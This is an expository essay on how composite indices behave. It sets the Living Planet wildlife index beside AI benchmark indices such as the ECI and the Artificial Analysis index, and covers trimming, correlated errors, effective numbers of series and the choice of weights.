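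In their published reply to Murali and colleagues, Leung's team argued that an index can still show a decline after this kind of trimming, even if a small minority of populations causes the decline. They simulated 10,000 populations, of which 5% had extreme declines, 2.5% had extreme increases and the rest had trends centred on zero. They then trimmed the simulated data and the real data up to 2014 in the same way.

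| Share removed from the two ends | Decline in simulated data | Decline in real data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 54% |
| 3% | 54% | 55% |
| 10% | 29% | 31% |
| 20% | 20% | 13% |

The first cuts remove about as many extreme increases as extreme declines, so they leave the surplus of declines in place. The simulated index was still slightly negative after cuts had removed 45% of the data. Murali and colleagues' result is therefore what one would expect if declines were clustered, so it cannot rule out clustering. The simulation shows that a small imbalance can reproduce the pattern, though other mixtures of trends might too.

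The makers of the LPI now repeat the trimming test for each edition. In 2026, Our World in Data reports, removing the most extreme 2.5% or 5% of populations changed the result by only a few percentage points, while removing the most extreme 10% reduced the decline from 73% to 64%. Two years earlier, removing the most extreme 10% left a decline of 61%, according to the Living Planet Index's *LPR2024 Technical Supplement* (2024). The supplement explains that trimming shrinks the decline because the steepest declines are larger than the steepest increases, and may also be more common in groups of animals that carry more weight in the index.

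Extreme series seem to matter less in the 2026 index than in the data that Leung and colleagues used. Trimming changes the 2026 decline from 73% to 64%, which is 78% as large on the logarithmic scale the LPI uses to average changes. In the older data, trimming 10% left 48% of the original decline on the same scale. The database has more than doubled in size since then, so the earlier finding that under 3% of populations drove the decline should not be applied to the 73% figure. Excluding short records affects the 2026 index much more than trimming does.

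### Would the method have missed global warming?

Loreau, Cardinale and colleagues (2022), in *Do not downplay biodiversity loss*, object to the mixture model itself, because it is built on year-to-year changes. They tried the same approach on global temperatures from 1880 to 2019. Plotted over time, the temperatures clearly rise. But the average yearly change is only 0.0082°C, and a standard statistical test cannot distinguish it from zero, because temperature often moves by a tenth of a degree or more in a year. They argue that a real decline in wildlife could go undetected in the same way. North America lost 29% of its birds in 48 years, or only about 0.7% a year.

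The average yearly change is not biased in this example. Multiplied by 139 yearly changes, 0.0082°C gives 1.1°C, which is all of the warming. The trouble is that one series is too noisy for the test to detect it. The LPI has thousands of series, and in their reply to Loreau and colleagues, Leung's team calculated that theirs could reveal an average decline as small as 0.2% a year. The calculation is easy to check. Yearly fluctuations have a typical size of 0.53 on the logarithmic scale, and the database held 14,700 populations with an average of 15 years of data, so the standard error is about

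0.53 / √(14,700 × 15) = 0.0011

and twice this is roughly 0.2%. The figure assumes that all populations share the same trend and fluctuate independently of one another, neither of which is quite true. Still, it is well below the 0.7% a year in the bird example.

In their reply, Leung's team also point out a danger in the alternative. They simulated a stable population over 50 years, 1,000 times. In about 80% of the simulations, fitting a line through the counts found a trend that did not exist, because each year's count depends on the previous one. Testing the yearly changes found a false trend in 5%.

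Loreau and colleagues argue more convincingly that the large group of "other" populations is too mixed to interpret. About 94% of populations in the database show either an increase or a decrease, so an average near zero mostly reflects rises and falls that cancel out. Leung and colleagues agree that gains in Europe do not make up for losses in Asia, which is why they also analysed each system separately.

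### Does depending on a few series make an index wrong?

Removing an extreme series can make an index misleading, as the two black rhino populations show. Tanzania's extreme series was accurate and mattered more than Botswana's. Without it, the index would show only Botswana's rise, although the two countries together lost 95% of their rhinos.

An extreme series can also be a mistake. Loreau and colleagues note that a population of five million losing 98% a year would be extinct in four years, and they doubt that the extreme clusters represent real extinctions. Leung and colleagues suggest that some may reflect animals moving in or out of the area where researchers were counting. A trimming test can't separate collapses from counting problems, because both produce extreme values, so someone has to check the records. The makers of the LPI check data as they enter it, and they don't delete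 outliers automatically, partly because outliers often come from regions and animal groups that are already poorly covered.

Trimming also provides no information about populations that nobody counted. Murali and colleagues found that the database contains more populations inside protected areas than chance would produce, so they suspect that the true trend is worse than the index indicates. Leung's team replied that this alone does not prove a bias in the trend. If the recorded collapses are real, the steep decline is a correct average for the monitored populations, even though most of them are not collapsing.

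### One benchmark out of ten

An average of AI benchmark scores can depend just as heavily on one component. Suppose that over a year the best scores rise from 80% to 82% on nine benchmarks and from 1% to 70% on a tenth. The average rises from 72.1% to 80.8%, and the tenth benchmark accounts for 6.9 of the 8.7 points gained.

A leave-one-out test shows this by recalculating the index without each component in turn. The index's gain is 9.4 points without any one of the nine steady benchmarks, but 2 points without the tenth. Anyone with the scores and weights can run this test on a weighted average like the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, where the same leap on a benchmark with a 15% weight would add 10.4 points.

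The leap can also make progress seem to slow the following year. If the nine benchmarks gain another two points each and the tenth goes from 70% to 75%, the average rises by only 2.3 points. That is about a quarter of the previous year's rise, although nine of the ten benchmarks improved by the same amount in both years.

Benchmark scores cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so one of ten equally weighted tests can never add more than ten points to the index in total. In the wildlife case, a collapsing population can pull a geometric mean down almost without limit. Extreme benchmark series also nearly always go up, because new tests start with low scores, while extreme wildlife series go in both directions. Trimming the largest gains would therefore tend to remove the newest and hardest tests, which are often the only ones where scores still have room to rise. The trimmed index would be steadier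 but could miss real progress.

Unlike a simple average, an index based on IRT, like the ECI, can adjust for a leap on one benchmark. If many models make the same leap while improving only a little on other benchmarks, the fit can give that benchmark a steep slope, so that the leap corresponds to a smaller gain in capability. At ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21, going from 1% to 70% corresponds to a gain of 26 ECI points, but at a slope of 0.5 the gain would be 11. A steep slope also gives a benchmark more influence over the estimates for models that score in its middle range. In an ordinary least-squares fit, a score's influence on the capability estimate depends on the square of the curve's steepness at that point, so a score of about 50% on ARC-AGI would count roughly seven times as much as the same score on WeirdML, whose slope is 0.08. A leave-one-out test of such an index requires a complete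 refit, because removing one benchmark also changes the estimated slopes and difficulties of the others.

### The leap on ARC-AGI-3

Something close to the invented example happened in 2026. On 25 March, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games that come without stated rules or goals. At launch, the foundation reported that people could solve all the games and that leading AI models scored under 1%. By November, several models scored above 97%.

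The size of the leap depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to the games. According to the ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it has chosen to keep. The "provider adapter" also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on previous work.

This became a dispute in July, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% in the official test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI was puzzled by the low score and reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that retaining the model's reasoning and condensing its context raised it. OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures a model together with its technical setup. ARC Prize replied that it avoids provider-specific settings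 to keep comparisons fair.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize published results for both harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *Results* page gives the later scores with the adapter. Zvi Mowshowitz reported the later scores on the standard harness in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (both November 2026).

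| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 79% | 97.7% |

Scores have risen by a very large amount since March on either harness. GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. But which of the two November models is ahead depends on the harness. In an average of ten equally weighted tests, the gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores would change the result by 3.7 points, twice what the nine steady benchmarks in the invented example gained in a year.

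The same test can dominate comparisons between models. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scores 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 91.3% on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-3. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scores 96.5%, 81.7% and 2.6%. A plain average of the first two tests puts Argon 5.8 points ahead, and adding the third increases its lead to 35.5 points. The average doesn't show that some of the gap on ARC-AGI-3 could come from the harness, or that it may also reflect a real difference that the two older tests, on which both models score highly, can no longer measure.

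### How the frontier depends on a few models

Charts of AI progress often show only the frontier, which statisticians call a running maximum. Models that fall short of the current record have no effect on it, however many there are or how quickly they improve. The LPI doesn't use a running maximum, and a wildlife index that tracked the largest population recorded so far could never show a decline.

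GPT-4 shows how much an index can depend on one model. It led the ECI for about a year after its release in March 2023, while the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). During that year, the frontier stayed flat at GPT-4's estimated score. If that estimate were three points too high, the index would overstate progress up to GPT-4 by three points and understate progress since then by the same amount. The flat stretch would also be too long, because later models would have had to beat an inflated score. These errors would affect any trend line fitted to the frontier.

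Records are more likely than other scores to be too high, because good luck helps a model set one. Suppose ten models are equally capable and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of two points. The best of the ten scores will on average be 3.1 points above the models' true level, and the best of 100 will be 5 points above. A growing number of releases can therefore raise the measured frontier even if no model is better than those before it. Testing one model at many settings and keeping its best score has a similar effect.

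The distortion is small when real progress is large compared with the errors. Luck could not plausibly take a model from under 1% to 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, for example. The distortion matters more when successive records are close together, because a lucky score can then hold the lead for months. Since GPT-4, leads have been shorter, so the frontier depends less on any one model, but more models now compete for each record.

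## Why many related series are less evidence than they seem

Leung and colleagues calculated that the wildlife database could reveal an average decline as small as 0.2% a year. The calculation treats the database's 14,700 populations as independent evidence, but they are only partly independent. A drought can hit every bird in a region, closely related species tend to respond alike, and one survey programme may count dozens of populations by the same method. Many benchmarks likewise share a question format or authors, and developers train their models to do well on several of them at once. The models are related too, because many come from the same developer and most learn from much the same text.

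Averaging works because independent errors tend to cancel. Errors that the series share do not cancel, however many series there are.

### What fifty series are worth

Suppose that n series measure the same quantity, that each has an error with variance σ², and that the errors of any two series have a correlation of ρ. The error of their average then has a variance of

(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and this is just σ²/n. Otherwise the average is only as precise as one from a smaller number of independent series, known as the effective number:

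effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If we assume a correlation (ρ) of 0.2 between series, 50 series count as 50/10.8, or about 4.6, independent series. The true margin of error is then 3.3 times as wide as one calculated as if the series were independent.

| Number of series | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 14.5 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| 500 | 19.3 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
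| No limit | 20 | 5 | 2 |

The effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, so going from 50 series to 500 adds almost nothing when ρ is 0.2. In a very large collection, even a tiny correlation matters. If the yearly fluctuations of the 14,700 populations had an average correlation of just 0.001, they would be equivalent to 936 independent populations. The smallest detectable decline would be about four times as large, which is more than the 0.7% a year by which North American bird numbers fell. The 0.001 is only an illustration, but it shows how much the original figure depends on the populations fluctuating independently.

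Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to AI models that act as judges. Nine models from seven families labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli counted an error wherever a model disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators. The errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges, and adding more similar models could not raise that number above about 2.6. The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single model at 71.8%. A majority vote of simulated independent judges was right about 94% of the time.

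### Correlated scores and correlated errors

The ρ in the formula is the correlation between errors, not the correlation between scores. Suppose that capability varies among models with a variance of 4, and that every benchmark adds an independent error with a variance of 1. Scores on any two benchmarks then have a correlation of 0.8, because some models are better than others. Using 0.8 as ρ would make 12 benchmarks look equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, when they actually count as 12 because their errors are independent.

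Now suppose the errors have a correlation of 0.2. The correlation between scores rises only from 0.80 to 0.84, but the effective number of benchmarks falls from 12 to fewer than four. A table of correlations between benchmark scores is therefore a poor guide to how much independent evidence the benchmarks provide.

Measuring shared errors directly requires knowing the right answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with the 13% expected from random choices. On another leaderboard, with 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even across companies.

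A model's wrong answer on a benchmark usually reflects a real limit in its ability, but when that model grades other models, the same mistake makes their scores inaccurate. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than themselves, because the judges accepted wrong answers that they would also have given.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions, and suggests overlapping training data as one cause. But some of this correlation is unavoidable. If three forecasters each give an event a 50% chance, all three will be wrong by the same amount in the same direction, even if they relied on entirely different sources.

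A benchmark score's error is the gap between the score and the capability it is supposed to represent. Leaked questions, an unsuitable harness and training aimed at a particular test format can all cause errors, and several benchmarks can share the same error. But nobody can observe the capability itself, so ρ is unknown for an AI index.

### Wildlife trends with dependence included

Ecologists have an advantage here, because they know where each population lives and how closely its species is related to others. Johnson, Beckerman and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing uncertainty in the status of biodiversity change*, used this information to re-estimate average trends in ten well-known datasets. Together these cover more than 30,000 populations, and one of them is the Living Planet data. The researchers fitted three models to each dataset:

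- The random intercept model lets populations differ in size but assumes that they all have the same trend.
- The random slope model lets populations, species, sites and regions have their own trends.
- The correlated effect model also expects similar trends in neighbouring sites and in closely related species, and expects each year's count to resemble the last.

More than nine in ten of the 44 earlier studies and methods they reviewed used a version of one of the first two models. The table shows how many of the ten datasets had a clear upward or downward trend under each model, at two levels of certainty.

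| Model | Clear trend at 95% | Clear trend at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Random intercept | 8 | 9 |
| Random slope | 4 | 7 |
| Correlated effect | 0 | 4 |

On average, the trend's uncertainty was 26 times as large under the correlated effect model as under the random intercept model, and 3.4 times as large as under the random slope model. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of independent series, so a 3.4-fold increase is roughly equivalent to losing nine in ten of them. Correlation between nearby places contributed the most.

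The choice of model also changed some of the trends. The Living Planet data showed a decline under the random intercept model, no change under the random slope model, and a steep but very uncertain decline under the correlated effect model.

A more complex model can widen the margins of error without being more accurate, so Johnson and colleagues also tested the models' predictions. They removed the last count from half of the series and had each model estimate it. The typical error was 24.4% for the random intercept model, 18.3% for random slopes and 16.1% for correlated effects. When they removed whole populations and predicted their trends, the error fell from 28.9% with random slopes to 18.3% with correlated effects. Accounting for the relationships between places and between species therefore improves predictions.

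Johnson and colleagues stress that populations may have grown on average, or may have declined far more than anyone has supposed, so the zero in the table does not mean that wildlife is stable. Their analysis is also not a direct test of the LPI's 73%, because they dropped series with gaps or zeros, kept only the longer half of the series in most datasets, and did not include the LPI's own method among the three models.

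*When does modelling dependence change the target of biodiversity indicators?* (Pescott, 2026) raises the more basic problem that the correlated effect model may estimate a different quantity. Suppose that nine neighbouring populations fall by 2% a year and a tenth, far away, grows by 2%. The plain average is a fall of 1.6%. A model that treats the nine as near-copies gives them together about as much influence as the distant population, so its average is close to zero. The plain average describes the ten monitored populations, while the model's average is closer to an estimate of some wider process that produced them. Pescott accepts that ignoring dependence can understate uncertainty, but argues that better predictions do not show that the model estimates the average LPI readers expect.

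The correction is even harder to apply to AI. In a wildlife index, correlation between populations reduces the evidence for an average trend. An index like the ECI is meant to measure the variation that benchmarks share, so discounting benchmarks because their scores agree would discount capability along with shared errors.

### How strongly benchmarks agree

Epoch AI calculated rank correlations among 15 benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Models that are good at maths therefore tend to be good at coding too, and Epoch cites this as a reason for having a single index.

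It also warns that wide time spans inflate the correlations. METR's time horizon results run from a version of GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, whose order is more likely to differ between tests. In the invented example, reducing the variance of capability from 4 to 0.25 would lower the correlation between scores from 0.8 to 0.2, with the benchmarks and their errors unchanged. Some of Epoch's pairs also share as few as five models, and with five models even a rank correlation of 0.9 is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

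The choice of models can reverse a correlation. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, found a correlation of about +0.5 between a maths benchmark and a reasoning benchmark across 4,576 models, but −0.64 in a selected group of 188. They attribute the reversal to model size.

Two analyses measured how strongly benchmarks still agree after removing the effect of release date. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve selected benchmarks from Artificial Analysis. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and release date accounted for half of the variation in the leading factor. Removing the date trend lowered that factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks from 74.5% to 59.6%. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) removed the date trend for 19 models and five benchmarks, and the average correlation fell from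 0.82 to 0.71. Release date therefore explains some of the agreement, but much of it remains. The date trend that both analyses removed includes real progress, so the lower figures are not simply more accurate.

### General capability and "Claudiness"

Principal component analysis looks for the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation among models as possible. That sum is the first component. If k benchmarks all have a correlation of r with one another, its share of the variation is

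(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

For twelve benchmarks with a correlation of 0.79, this gives 81%, close to the 79.4% that Zhu measured. A large first component is therefore mostly another way of describing a high average correlation, and the warning about time spans applies to it too.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component of the data behind the ECI captures about half the variation. All its weights are positive, so Epoch reads it as general capability. This share is not directly comparable with Zhu's, because Epoch used more varied benchmarks and filled in many missing scores using those of similar models.

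A second, weaker component is borderline statistically significant. Models score high on it if they do well at computer-use and agentic tasks but badly at vision and very hard maths. Epoch named it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, while the five lowest were from OpenAI. An index with several axes could show this pattern, but a single number cannot.

Epoch AI considers two explanations for the first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well models do on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves it raises scores on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work, but developers improve them all at the same time because customers want them all. The benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

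The difference matters most for tasks that no developer has worked on. A higher index score is good evidence that a model will also do better on those tasks in the deep world, but not in the contingent one. Epoch sees "Claudiness" as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced maths. It considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence, though that spending might also improve general ability. An unusual benchmark that no model had trained for would be a better test, but outsiders don't know what the models have trained on.

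Psychologists have had a similar argument about human intelligence for more than a century. Krakauer notes that the first component of human test scores typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation, but that this does not prove a single mental capacity causes the pattern. The same pattern can arise if every test draws on an overlapping sample of many small abilities. In AI, model size is another possible explanation. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that a dominant factor in the scores of open models appeared to be a proxy for their size, and that it disappeared from a statistical model that accounted for size separately.

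### Is the common factor weakening?

Krakauer also argues that general capability has become less dominant as models have specialised, citing the first component's share on four older benchmarks in successive periods.

| Period | Models | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

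This is weak evidence of a decline, as Krakauer partly acknowledges. Four models are too few to estimate the pattern, and the first component must then account for at least a third of the variation whatever the scores are. Later models also score close to the maximum on some of these tests, so their scores differ less and errors make up more of the differences. This lowers the correlations even if the models have not specialised. When Krakauer added models one at a time instead of splitting them into periods, the first component's share peaked at 95.5% and ended at 93.3%. Zhu's 79.4% comes from a newer and much larger set of scores, from July 2026, and gives no sign that the common factor has split into separate factors.

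### What a strong common factor supports

A strong common factor makes it reasonable to rank models roughly with one number and to estimate missing scores. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) finds that many benchmark scores can be inferred from others, but cautions that this does not make those benchmarks unnecessary. A benchmark that agrees with the rest today may be the first to show a new difference between models.

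A single number also loses some information. Zhu hid each benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the others. With the best-fitting methods, three factors predicted the four benchmarks of professional and agentic work better than one did. The gain was small, about 4% of the variation in scores, and one factor did better than three with methods based on decision trees.

The common factor does not show how fast capability is growing, because Epoch's correlations use only how the models rank. It also cannot rule out shared errors. If developers trained their models on the formats most benchmarks use, scores would rise together and the common factor could look stronger, even if the models were no better at other work.

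### Copies of models and copies of sources

IRT assumes that, once a model's ability is known, its answer to one question gives no further information about its answer to another. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Cartography* on a leaderboard of more than 4,000 open models. They tried six statistical structures, some with a separate factor for each benchmark, and some questions remained related under all six. Treating such questions as independent makes the estimate of a model's ability look more precise than it is.

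Many of the models are also near-copies, made by fine-tuning, merging or compressing a few originals. Counting each as a new model exaggerates the evidence for any pattern among them. Hardy and colleagues found that who contributed a model accounted for about 9% of the variation in scores, twice as much as its architecture. After they adjusted for such influences, about 90% of models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one of those in the top 1% kept its place. The indices of leading models contain fewer amateur copies, but Artificial Analysis often lists one model several times, at different reasoning settings.

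A set of results can also come mostly from one source. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, collected 71 quantitative results about AI progress and found that 52 of them, or 73%, came from METR's time-horizon programme. To measure this concentration, Costa squared each source's share of the results, added the squares to get 0.542, and took the reciprocal. By this measure, the 16 sources are equivalent to 1.85 sources of equal size.

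The collection is an audit sample, and Costa chose many of its AI systems for a planned comparison of computing power with capability, which needed METR's data. The 73% is therefore not METR's share of all the evidence on AI progress. But the 52 results are not fully independent. The sample has METR horizons at both 50% and 80% success for 26 systems, which would account for all 52, and METR calculates a system's two horizons from the same fitted curve. An error in a task's estimated length could affect all 52 results.

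Even Epoch's and METR's measures are not fully independent. Epoch AI says that every benchmark in its correlation analysis is an input to the ECI, and METR's time horizon is one of those benchmarks. The ECI has about 40 inputs, so this can explain only a small part of the agreement between the two measures. A larger overlap is that both cover many of the same models, so an unusually strong release raises both at once.

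## Who sets the weights and what they change

A plain average gives every series the same weight, so a group of related series can dominate it while adding little evidence. The LPI had this problem with the birds and mammals of Europe and North America, which ecologists have counted far more thoroughly than tropical frogs or fish. When its makers changed the weights, the average decline nearly tripled on the same data.

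### Weighting wildlife by number of species

*The Diversity-Weighted Living Planet Index* (McRae, Deinet and Freeman, 2017) calculates the index with two weighting methods, using data on 14,152 populations of 3,706 species. The older method averages all species within each of six groups (tropical and temperate animals on land, in fresh water and at sea) and weights the groups equally. The newer method still gives land, fresh water and sea equal weight, but weights the 57 animal groups within them by their number of known species.

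| Change from 1970 to 2012 | Older weights | Weights by species |
|---|---|---|
| Land | −15% | −38% |
| Fresh water | −46% | −81% |
| Sea | +12% | −36% |
| World | −20% | −58% |

(The paper's abstract prints the first figure as a rise of 15%, but its detailed results show a fall.)

In the Palearctic, which covers Europe, North Africa and northern Asia, the new weights turned a 38% rise in the plain average of the region's species into a 30% fall. They cut the influence of birds by more than half and more than tripled that of fish. Both averages are calculated correctly. The plain average describes the species that ecologists happened to monitor, while the weighted one estimates the trend for all known species, which is what most readers want to know.

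The published margins of error don't account for the choice of weights, because they come from resampling the data with the weights held fixed. The 95% range for the global decline is 7% to 31% with the older weights and 48% to 66% with the newer ones. The gap between the two estimates is wider than either range.

The correction's drawback is that it gives the most weight to the sparsest data. The database held 492 of the 725 bird species of North America, but only 18 of the 2,480 reptile and amphibian species of sub-Saharan Africa. Each of those birds represents about 1.5 known species, while each of the 18 reptiles and amphibians represents about 138. A bad record for one of the 18 can therefore distort the index far more than a bad record for one of the birds.

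McRae and colleagues tested this by removing every group with data on less than 1% of its species. The global decline became slightly steeper, but the difference was not statistically significant. So the groups with the least data were not producing the decline, though another 12 land and freshwater groups had data on only 1% to 10% of their species. Weights also cannot replace missing records within a region. Most of the Palearctic data come from Europe, so the index largely uses European animals to represent Asian ones.

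The number of species is a defensible weight, but McRae and colleagues mention genetic diversity, ecological function and types of habitat as alternatives. Giving land, fresh water and sea a third each is also a judgement, though its effect is modest. If fresh water had half the weight in the 2026 index and the other two shared the rest equally, the 73% decline would become 77%. If fresh water had a tenth, it would become 67%. All three components are falling, so no set of weights could turn the decline into growth. Weights matter most when components move in different directions, as they did in the Palearctic.

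### The weights in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Ecologists can base their weights on an external standard, the list of known vertebrate species, much as statisticians base the weights in a consumer price index on household spending. Nobody has a list of all the tasks that make up intelligence, so an AI index cannot be representative in the same way. Its makers have to decide what matters or use a statistical model to set the weights.

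Artificial Analysis divides the weight in version 5.0.1 of its index as follows.

| Category | Evaluation | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Long office projects | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business apps | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Reasoning over long documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line tasks | 10% |
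| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific command-line tasks | 15% |
| | CritPt (hard subset) | Physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience, accuracy | Factual knowledge | 10% |
| | AA-Omniscience, hallucination | Avoiding made-up answers | 5% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Knowledge and reasoning questions | 10% |

The four categories count equally, but the tests within them do not. AA-Briefcase, for example, makes up 60% of the knowledge work category. The two command-line tests are in different categories, but together they have a quarter of the total weight, as much as any one category. A model that is unusually good at using a command line could therefore gain in both coding and science.

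The ratio of two weights determines how much improvement on one measure counts the same as a given improvement on another. Cutting the hallucination rate from 80% to 20% adds three points to the index, the same as a 20-point gain on FrontierCode. A programmer and a librarian might reasonably disagree about whether those two improvements are equally valuable.

### How weights reverse a ranking

Suppose that model A is better at coding and model B is better at science.

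| | Coding | Science | Equal weights | 40% coding, 60% science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 50 | 65 | 62 |
| Model B | 60 | 66 | 63 | 63.6 |

Model A leads when coding and science have equal weights, and Model B leads when coding gets 40% and science gets 60%. The two models tie when coding gets 44.4%. Someone who thinks coding and science matter about equally, but has no reason to prefer a coding weight of 50% to one of 44%, cannot say which model is better overall.

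Real models can be just as uneven. Machine-learning researcher Raschka's gallery of models lists their scores in each category of the Artificial Analysis index. In early November 2026, Mistral Large 4 scored 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general ability, with a total of 26.0. The total would be 30.9 if knowledge work had half the weight and the other categories shared the rest equally, or 21.7 if science had half instead.

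### Hidden weights

A test's stated weight determines how much the index moves when a score on that test changes by one point. The test's contribution to the differences between models also depends on how much their scores on it vary.

Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, illustrate this with a university dean who scores staff on publications, teaching and administration, and takes a plain average. Suppose that the three scores are unrelated, and that publications have a variance of 7 while the other two have a variance of 1. Publications then account for 7/9 of the variation in the average, or 78%, and each of the others for only 1/9, or 11%. (The paper prints 1/63 for the smaller share, but its own formula gives 1/9.)

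As a benchmark saturates, it loses influence on a composite index even if its published weight stays the same. Suppose an old test and a new test have equal weight, but models' scores have a standard deviation of 2 points on the old test and 20 on the new one. The new test then contributes ten times as much to the typical gap between models.

The conversion of AA-Briefcase's Elo rating has a similar effect. Artificial Analysis divides by 2,000, so a 400-point Elo gap between two models becomes 0.2. At the stated weight of 15%, that gap is worth three points on the index. Dividing by 1,000 would make it worth six points without changing the stated weight.

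An index-maker can give every test the same spread by dividing each test's scores by their standard deviation. But Paruolo and colleagues point out that averages and spreads change between editions of an index, which makes the editions harder to compare.

Even when measures have equal spreads, correlation affects how much each one counts. If the dean's three scores have equal spreads, and teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other but none with publications, then publications account for 23% of the variation in the average, and teaching and administration for 66% each. (The shares add up to more than 100% because teaching and administration overlap.) A researcher could complain that teaching counts nearly three times as much as publications, although the formula treats them alike. *Purely analytic composites* (2026) describes these shares as implicit weights, which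 favour the measures that correlate most with the others.

Paruolo and colleagues examined six published indices, including the Human Development Index and two university rankings. In many cases, a measure's stated importance was very different from its share of the variation in the index. Often, because of how the measures were correlated, no set of positive weights could have produced the stated importance.

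A test's importance can also sensibly mean how much an index rises when a developer improves a model on that test alone, rather than the test's share of the variation. The stated weight determines that rise, whatever the correlations are. Even a test with a weight of zero can correlate strongly with the index if it measures the same skills as the tests that count. Developers can therefore use the stated weights to see which improvements would raise the index most, while readers can use the correlations to see what the differences between models mostly reflect.

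An index can also give one skill more weight by including several similar measures. *FinTrace* (2026), a benchmark of financial tasks, averages nine measures equally. AI judges score six of them, so those six carry 67% of the total weight. When the researchers gave them half the weight instead, the ranking hardly changed. Kendall's τ between the two rankings was 0.974, on a scale from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones, which means only about 1% of pairs of models changed places. Hidden weights are worth looking for, but they do not always affect the result.

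### Weights in an item response model

The ECI has no stated weights. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a Bayesian version of IRT, in which each benchmark's influence depends on the curve that the software fits to its scores. A steep curve gives a benchmark extra influence over the scores of models whose capability is near the benchmark's difficulty, but this extra influence fades quickly as the gap widens. The comparison of ARC-AGI and WeirdML below uses the same slopes and least-squares fit as before.

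| Model's ECI | Relative influence |
|---|---|
| 145 (near the difficulty of both) | ARC-AGI counts about 7 times as much |
| 155 | ARC-AGI counts about 1.4 times as much |
| 165 | WeirdML counts about 13 times as much |

Epoch AI's Bayesian fit would give somewhat different ratios, but the pattern follows from the shape of the curves. Epoch notes that benchmarks with steep curves are likely to saturate quickly, while those with shallow curves can separate models over a wider range.

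Benchmark writers partly determine these curves. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a test whose questions are all about equally hard is very sensitive to capabilities near that level and insensitive elsewhere. Mixing easy and hard questions widens the range but makes the test less precise at each level. A writer who chooses questions of similar difficulty may therefore unintentionally give the benchmark a steep curve and a large influence on some models' ECI.

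The slope also depends on how well a benchmark's scores correlate with scores on the others. If a test measures a skill that has little to do with general capability, its scores barely rise with the ECI. The software fits a shallow curve, and the test gets little influence, however useful the skill is. *A four axis bayesian epoch capabilities index* avoids some of this by estimating four skills and how much each counts in each benchmark. But the result is a profile of four scores, and combining them into a single number requires choosing weights again.

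Economists have had similar trouble with statistical weights. Paruolo and colleagues report that the weights in the Product Market Regulation Index once came from principal component analysis but were later set by a simpler, more transparent method. Weights from principal component analysis are hard to explain, and they reflect variation in the data rather than anyone's view of what is important.

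### What it takes for a total to make sense

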